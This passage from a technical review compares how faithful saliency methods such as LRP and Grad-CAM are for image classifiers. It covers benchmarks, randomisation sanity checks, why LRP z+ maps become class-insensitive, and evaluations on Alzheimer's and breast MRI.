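| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
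| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

LRP did best by a wide margin and Grad-CAM did worst. The order was nearly the same for the complex questions and for questions about colour, where LRP put 87% of its mass on the target and Grad-CAM put 9%. The colour questions are a useful check because the network can find the answer only on the object.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Grad-CAM, because its map comes from the last convolutional layer and has to be enlarged, while the other methods produce maps at pixel resolution. The enlarged map's blurred highlights can't fit inside a small sphere. On large targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy equals that of gradient saliency.

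The mass scores also depend on how the researchers combined the three colour channels into one number per pixel. They tried ten ways for each method and reported the best, which for mass accuracy involved squaring the values. Squaring makes bright pixels count for more. If the target has a value of 3 and the background has 1, the target has 75% of the mass before squaring and 90% after. The researchers skipped this step for Grad-CAM because its maps have only one channel. Grad-CAM still came last over all targets on rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the pixels. Squaring a single positive value per pixel doesn't change that order.

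Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's poor result to its averaging step, which dilutes the derivatives. This is plausible for a Relation Network, because a cell's importance depends on the question and on the other cells in its pairs. Grad-CAM might not do as badly on ResNet-50, because that network's head averages each channel, so a single weight per channel is exact.

The researchers also used the same benchmark to choose each method's settings. LRP's high score comes from its best version, which used the z+ rule in all the hidden layers and the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the pixels. LRP-ε performed very poorly when used in every layer. Integrated gradients depended just as much on its settings, and its mass accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the reference image was black instead of the average colour.

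CLEVR-XAI specifies which object a network should use, which differs slightly from which object it did use. For example, a shadow could help the network recognise a shape, but the masks leave shadows out. The network's high accuracy on random arrangements of objects makes it likely that it mostly relied on the right ones. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 on questions the network answered with more than 99.999% confidence, so some of the spread in the other maps may reflect the network's uncertainty.

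### Replacing trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that don't require a known answer. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, in a single layer or in more and more layers, starting at the output. The other retrains the network on images with shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes in either test, it can't show much about what the original network learned.

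Later papers agree that guided backpropagation failed and that gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed, but they differ on some other methods. Draelos and Carin list gradient × input among the failures, while Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, mention only guided backpropagation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds deconvolution, a related method.

Draelos and Carin argue that gradient × input fails because it multiplies the gradient by the image, which keeps the photograph's outlines visible whatever the derivatives are. For guided backpropagation, they cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that its handling of ReLUs and max pooling partly reconstructs the image.

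Some of the original pictures were also wrong because of a bug in the 2018 code. Sixt and colleagues found that the bug left the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. Guided backpropagation still failed after they corrected the bug, because its map for VGG-16 stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

They also extended the test to several forms of LRP, using SSIM to compare maps for 200 ImageNet images before and after randomisation. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical pictures. With the z+ rule, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they randomised some of the convolutional layers.

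The z+ maps were also almost the same for every class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The similarity was again close to 1 for the methods that had failed the randomisation test, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

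### Why maps for different classes converge

LRP multiplies the starting relevance by one matrix of shares per layer, and under the z+ rule no share is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one under fairly general conditions, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form

$$C = c\,\gamma^\top$$

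where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors. If $v$ is the relevance at the start of the chain, the result is

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^\top v)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so changing the class can only change the map's brightness or sign, not the pattern $c$. Rescaling the map for display removes the difference in brightness.

A network with two neurons per layer can show the effect. Suppose each neuron passes three quarters of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one quarter to the other neuron in that layer. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). After one layer, these become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and each further layer halves the difference between them.

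If the smaller contributions are negative instead and the rule is LRP-0, a neuron with contributions of 6 and −2 has shares of 1.5 and −0.5, and the difference between the classes doubles at every layer.

| Layers passed | z+ rule, first class | z+ rule, second class | LRP-0, first class | LRP-0, second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
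| 2 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.625 | 2.5, −1.5 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.516, 0.484 | 0.484, 0.516 | 16.5, −15.5 | −15.5, 16.5 |

The repeated averaging that makes z+ maps smooth therefore also removes the differences between classes.

The proof doesn't cover networks in which two groups of neurons never share inputs, because relevance in one group can't mix with relevance in the other. Convolutions mix only neighbouring cells, so convergence across the whole image is slower than in fully connected layers.

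Sixt and colleagues therefore measured convergence in trained networks. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all the modified backward rules except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. The αβ rule with α = 5 and β = −4 was a partial exception because it converged less strongly on VGG-16, though its maps were rather noisy. The more common setting of α = 2 and β = −1 did converge.

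DeepLIFT provides a good test of the explanation. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. Removing this interaction made DeepLIFT converge too, as the theory predicted.

Class-insensitive maps are easy to miss on ImageNet because most photographs contain one main object. Contrastive LRP is meant to restore the differences between classes by subtracting a map for all the other classes, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the relevance still converges before the subtraction.

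### What composites change

Sixt and colleagues also tested two of the common composites, which use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, where mixing under the z+ rule is fastest. When they randomised VGG-16, the maps did change, but mostly in the brightness of each region. The fine pattern within a region stayed much the same.

This fits the mathematics. The fully connected layers determine how much relevance each area of the last grid receives, so different classes can highlight different areas. Below that grid, the relevance within each area converges to a pattern that depends little on the relevance passed down from higher layers. A pixel-level LRP map for VGG-16 can therefore highlight the right region for a class even though its fine detail depends little on that class. Such a map distinguishes classes about as coarsely as Grad-CAM does, although it looks much sharper.

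For ResNet-50, composites didn't prevent convergence across the whole image. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7×7 grid, where a few 3×3 filters can mix most of the cells. But Rao and colleagues found that a similar composite localised well on image grids with ResNet-152. The larger input may be part of the reason, since it gives a final grid of 14×14 cells, where opposite corners take more layers to mix.

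### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can change completely when the weights are randomised and still be useless. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would pass every randomisation test, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these tests necessary but not sufficient.

Conversely, a faithful map may stay partly the same, because randomising layers from the output downwards leaves all the activations below them unchanged. If every channel is zero at some cell of the last convolutional layer, that cell contributes nothing to the output of either the trained or the randomised network, so Grad-CAM and LRP correctly give it a value of zero in both cases. Some similarity between the maps is therefore not evidence of a fault, but it isn't obvious how much is too much.

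*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2022) criticises this form of the test as a way to evaluate explanations. Arras and colleagues object that it produces explanations of a different model from the one people want to understand. They suspect that tests which alter the model are too far from the original prediction to rank methods precisely.

Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z+ map, so Sixt and colleagues compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity. They therefore counted a map as unchanged even if all its evidence for the class had become evidence against it. This is reasonable for testing whether the pattern changed, but a reader looking at the colours would see a large difference.

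The randomisation test can be run in different ways, and the order in which layers are randomised can also affect the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled a network's weights and compared the resulting maps from a masking-based method with the original map. For the fourth layer listed, the correlation with the original was 0.92 when only that layer was shuffled, 0.02 when every layer from the output down to it was shuffled, and −0.18 when every layer from the input up to it was shuffled. These figures don't apply directly to LRP or Grad-CAM.

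Recent papers still use the test, some more cautiously than others. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it as a measure of fidelity and describes a version that makes the results more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 to test its own variant of LRP. It acknowledges the published criticism of the test and treats the result as a complementary measure of sensitivity to the weights.

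### Why the rankings differ

Much like LRP with the z+ rule, guided backpropagation does well in both tests with known answers but fails the randomisation test.

| Method | DiFull | CLEVR-XAI, mass on target | Random weights in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | near perfect | 0.49 | map changes |
| Gradient × input | near perfect | 0.43 | reports differ |
| Grad-CAM | also marks the disconnected object | 0.09 | map changes |
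| LRP, z+ rule | near perfect on the standard networks | 0.85 | pattern hardly changes |
| Guided backpropagation | near perfect | 0.58 | map hardly changes |

Grad-CAM's results are fairly easy to reconcile. Randomising the classification head changes the channel weights and therefore the map, so Grad-CAM passes. The test doesn't check whether the original map marked the right cells, and the averaging causes errors in which cells are marked.

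LRP's results seem harder to reconcile, and differences in network depth are unlikely to explain them fully. Arras and colleagues got good maps from a 12-layer network and suggest that convergence might become important only in networks with very many layers. But Sixt and colleagues found almost complete convergence with the z+ rule in a six-layer network.

A better explanation is probably that the two experiments change different things. Sixt and colleagues keep the image and its activations fixed and change only the class being explained. In CLEVR-XAI, a new question changes the activations, which the z+ rule uses to calculate its shares. The map can therefore move to another object even if the starting relevance has almost no effect on the pattern. On this reading, the z+ rule can show which object a network's activations emphasise without showing why the network gave one answer rather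 than another for the same image and question.

Other tests also produce disagreements of this kind. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite the LATEC benchmark, which compared 17 methods on 20 measures in 7,560 combinations and found that conflicting measures made the rankings unreliable.

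## Comparisons on medical images

Medical images are useful for comparing saliency maps because doctors already know which parts of the body many diseases affect. Alzheimer's disease, for example, kills cells mainly in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and the resulting shrinkage is visible on MRI scans. Software can also align brain scans so that each region is in roughly the same place in every image, which lets researchers average maps over many patients or add up the values in each region.

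*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviews 75 studies and points out that there is usually no ground truth for the maps. Most comparisons therefore rely on visual judgement, stability or agreement with known anatomy.

### Maps from retrained networks

Most of the brain-imaging benchmarks that Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues collected in 2022 used MRI scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research database. Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, used ADNI scans to test how stable maps are when a network is retrained. They trained the same network ten times from different random starting weights and made maps with gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion.

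They averaged each run's maps and measured the distance between the averages from different runs. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review that covers the experiment, this distance was about ten times smaller for the first three methods than for occlusion. LRP was the most repeatable overall, and its ten highest-ranked brain regions changed the least.

This supports LRP only if all ten networks relied on the same regions, and retrained networks may not. In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019), Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues trained a mask that altered the grey matter in patients' scans until the network no longer detected the disease. The masking method passed their stability checks, but retraining the network changed which regions the mask altered, although the network's performance stayed the same.

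If retrained networks rely on different regions, a faithful method should produce different maps for them. Guided backpropagation was among the most stable methods in Eitel and Ritter's test, but its maps barely change even when the weights are random, so its stability may not show that it is faithful. The same doubt applies to LRP with the z+ rule.

Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, compared gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and two forms of occlusion on the same network. The occlusion methods covered either square patches or whole brain regions. All four methods highlighted areas known to be involved in Alzheimer's, such as the inferior and middle temporal gyrus, but their maps didn't all agree closely. The average maps from the two gradient methods were similar, while the map from covering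 whole regions differed from all the others.

### LRP on patients and healthy controls

*Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) compared LRP with guided backpropagation on 969 ADNI scans from 193 Alzheimer's patients and 151 healthy controls. The network had four convolutional layers and classified 87.96% of the test scans correctly. Most of the analysis used the αβ rule with β = 0, which is the z+ rule.

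The guided backpropagation and LRP maps looked fairly similar when averaged over the patients. For the controls, the guided backpropagation maps were about as bright as for the patients, while the LRP maps were much dimmer. Böhle and colleagues conclude that LRP shows the evidence for Alzheimer's in a particular person.

Part of this difference arises because LRP divides up the network's output score. The researchers always mapped the Alzheimer's score, which was usually below 0.5 for the controls, so even a method that spread the score evenly over the whole brain would give dimmer maps for controls.

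The guided backpropagation maps were brightest for misclassified scans, mostly controls that the network classified as patients. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the network had low confidence on these scans, so small changes could easily alter its decision. One would expect this of a sensitivity map, especially since the network's output was a softmax probability, which changes fastest when the two classes are about equally likely.

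The researchers also compared the maps with hippocampal volume. Among correctly classified patients, volume had a correlation of −0.560 with the LRP relevance in the hippocampus, so patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.096, which could easily be due to chance. Raising β to 1, which gives more weight to negative contributions, weakened the LRP correlation to −0.361.

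This is better evidence than the brightness of the maps, but it has a similar weakness. A smaller hippocampus may raise the Alzheimer's score, which would increase the relevance of every region. Using the hippocampus's share of the total relevance would remove this effect.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues consider the study inconclusive because guided backpropagation is a weak baseline. They also question whether LRP is worth the effort, because it is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks, but that objection doesn't apply to the z+ maps in this study.

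### Overlap with a map of the disease

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, measured agreement with anatomy instead of judging it by eye. Their reference map combined 77 studies that reported 773 brain locations affected by Alzheimer's. They trained five 3D convolutional network architectures on ADNI scans from 250 patients and 252 controls.

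The study measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two maps share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that don't overlap. For the most accurate network, the best overlap with the reference was 0.55 for integrated gradients, 0.54 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.502 for LRP. The study didn't test plain Grad-CAM.

These scores are close, but the three maps may still have differed from each other. Suppose the reference covers 100 voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels). One map highlights 50 of them and 50 voxels elsewhere. A second map highlights the other 50 and a different 50 elsewhere. Both have a Dice coefficient of 0.5 with the reference and 0 with each other.

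### LRP and Grad-CAM on the same scans

In 2020, Dyrba and colleagues compared LRP, Grad-CAM and four other methods, but only by eye. Later papers describe the result differently, and a reader could conclude from them either that LRP and Grad-CAM agreed or that they didn't. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues report that the methods highlighted roughly the same regions but varied a lot in focus and smoothness, especially Grad-CAM. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) says that the LRP maps were focused and matched earlier findings about the disease, while the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps were more scattered and matched less well. A follow-up paper, *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2020), describes all the maps as similar except Grad-CAM's, which had much lower resolution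 and so lost regional detail.

Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also included both methods in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*. They applied eleven methods in total to ResNets and vision transformers trained on data from 2,754 people to detect Alzheimer's from a single MRI slice. For each method, they averaged the maps of everyone the network classified as having Alzheimer's and kept the brightest 10% of pixels.

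Most methods highlighted regions known to be relevant, such as the hippocampus, the cingulate gyrus and the area around the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces). The average Grad-CAM map also extended outside the brain, which Martin and colleagues attribute to upsampling or the choice of layer.

They then measured how much each method's maps for the ResNet overlapped with its maps for the transformer. On coronal slices, which show the hippocampus well, the Dice coefficient was 0.67 for LIME and 0.64 for gradient saliency. Two unrelated maps that each cover 10% of a slice would score about 0.1 on average, or 0.2 if both stayed within a brain that fills half the slice. Grad-CAM maps generally overlapped little, and on sagittal slices almost no method's maps overlapped.

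The researchers ran LRP only on the ResNets, so this comparison excludes it. The study therefore doesn't measure how closely LRP and Grad-CAM agree, even though it used both on the same scans.

Martin and colleagues suggest thinking of the methods as reviewers and the networks as sources of evidence. If the maps differ between methods in the same way for every network, the methods probably explain different things. If the maps differ between networks with every method, the networks have probably learned different features.

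They found that gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a gradient-based version of SHAP gave similar maps, and took this as support for the highlighted regions. But these methods are hardly independent, since they all use derivatives of the same network. Agreement between one of them and LIME, which uses only the network's outputs, would be stronger support.

### Breast MRI: equal scores from different maps

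*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven methods, not including LRP, on breast MRI. The dataset contained 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. One transformer processed the slices of each scan and a second combined the results. The model classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, though it was better at recognising malignant cases.

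In the deletion test, the researchers removed 5% of the patches at a time, most important first. The score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence, so a lower score is better. In the insertion test, they started from an empty image and restored the most important patches first, so a higher score is better.

They removed patches by replacing them with a fixed brightness or by attention masking, which excludes them from the transformer's calculations. The table compares three of the methods with removing patches in random order. Gradient attention rollout combines the attention tables of all layers and uses derivatives to make the map specific to a class.

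| Method | Deletion, black patches | Deletion, attention masking | Insertion, attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

With black patches, no method did much better than random. The patches were darker than anything in the test scans, so the model may have been reacting to the strange image rather than to the missing tissue. Attention masking avoids this problem and shows much clearer differences between the methods.

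With attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had the same deletion score of 0.336, yet their maps of a breast without a lesion looked different. The score is an average over all three classes, so the two methods may have scored differently on that scan. Different maps can also get the same score on a single scan. For example, if a model's confidence depends equally on two patches and halves when either is removed, a map that ranks the left patch first and a map that ranks the right patch first produce the same deletion curve. This seems more likely in a healthy breast, where there is no lesion to concentrate the evidence in one place.

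By contrast, all the class-specific methods highlighted a malignant tumour, although the Grad-CAM map was more diffuse, but their average deletion scores differed considerably. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM differ only in the averaging step, yet HiResCAM scored 0.417 and Grad-CAM 0.336. Their maps of the tumour would give a reader no reason to suspect this difference. In Böhle and colleagues' study, the average maps of Alzheimer's patients also looked alike, although only the LRP values were related to the size of the hippocampus.

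### Why anatomy can't separate the model from the method

An unfaithful method may highlight the hippocampus even when the network relied on something else. A map that highlights the hippocampus is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned something true about Alzheimer's, or that the method has revealed it. If the map highlights an unexpected region, either the network or the method could be at fault.

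Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays partly by using the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A faithful map for such a network should highlight these regions, even though this conflicts with what doctors know about the disease. A map that highlighted only the lungs would look more convincing but would hide the network's reliance on the other regions.

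Experts can also reject a map for leaving out something the network didn't need. In a study by Burduja and colleagues, radiologists rated Grad-CAM maps of brain scans that showed bleeding. They marked a map as incorrect if it missed any bleed, but the network needed to find only one to classify the scan correctly. Similarly, a network may recognise Alzheimer's from a few regions even though the disease affects many more, so a faithful map could overlap poorly with Wang and colleagues' reference.

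A map can also agree with anatomy for more than one reason. In Martin and colleagues' training data, the Alzheimer's patients were on average about five years older than the controls. The area around the ventricles changes with both age and dementia, so a map could highlight it whether the network detects the disease or partly detects age.

Wang and colleagues found that the map from a support vector machine, a simpler type of classifier, had an overlap of only 0.363 with the reference map. They suggest that deep networks learn more meaningful features. But the support vector machine's map came from a different technique, so its lower score could be due to the classifier, the technique or both.

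Comparisons of maps are more useful when only one part of the procedure changes at a time. *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* (Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues, 2024) compared LRP maps from a dementia model with maps from three control procedures that should have no connection with dementia. One control scrambled the input image, and another replaced the dementia model. If a control's maps matched the known pathology as well as the dementia model's maps did, the dementia model's match would not be evidence that it had learned about the disease. The researchers also tested separately how important the highlighted regions were for the model's prediction.

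*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends a similar combination for Grad-CAM on tissue images. It advises researchers to report which layer they used, check that the map changes when they randomise the weights or labels, test whether removing or adding the highlighted regions changes the model's confidence, and finally compare the map with experts' annotations.
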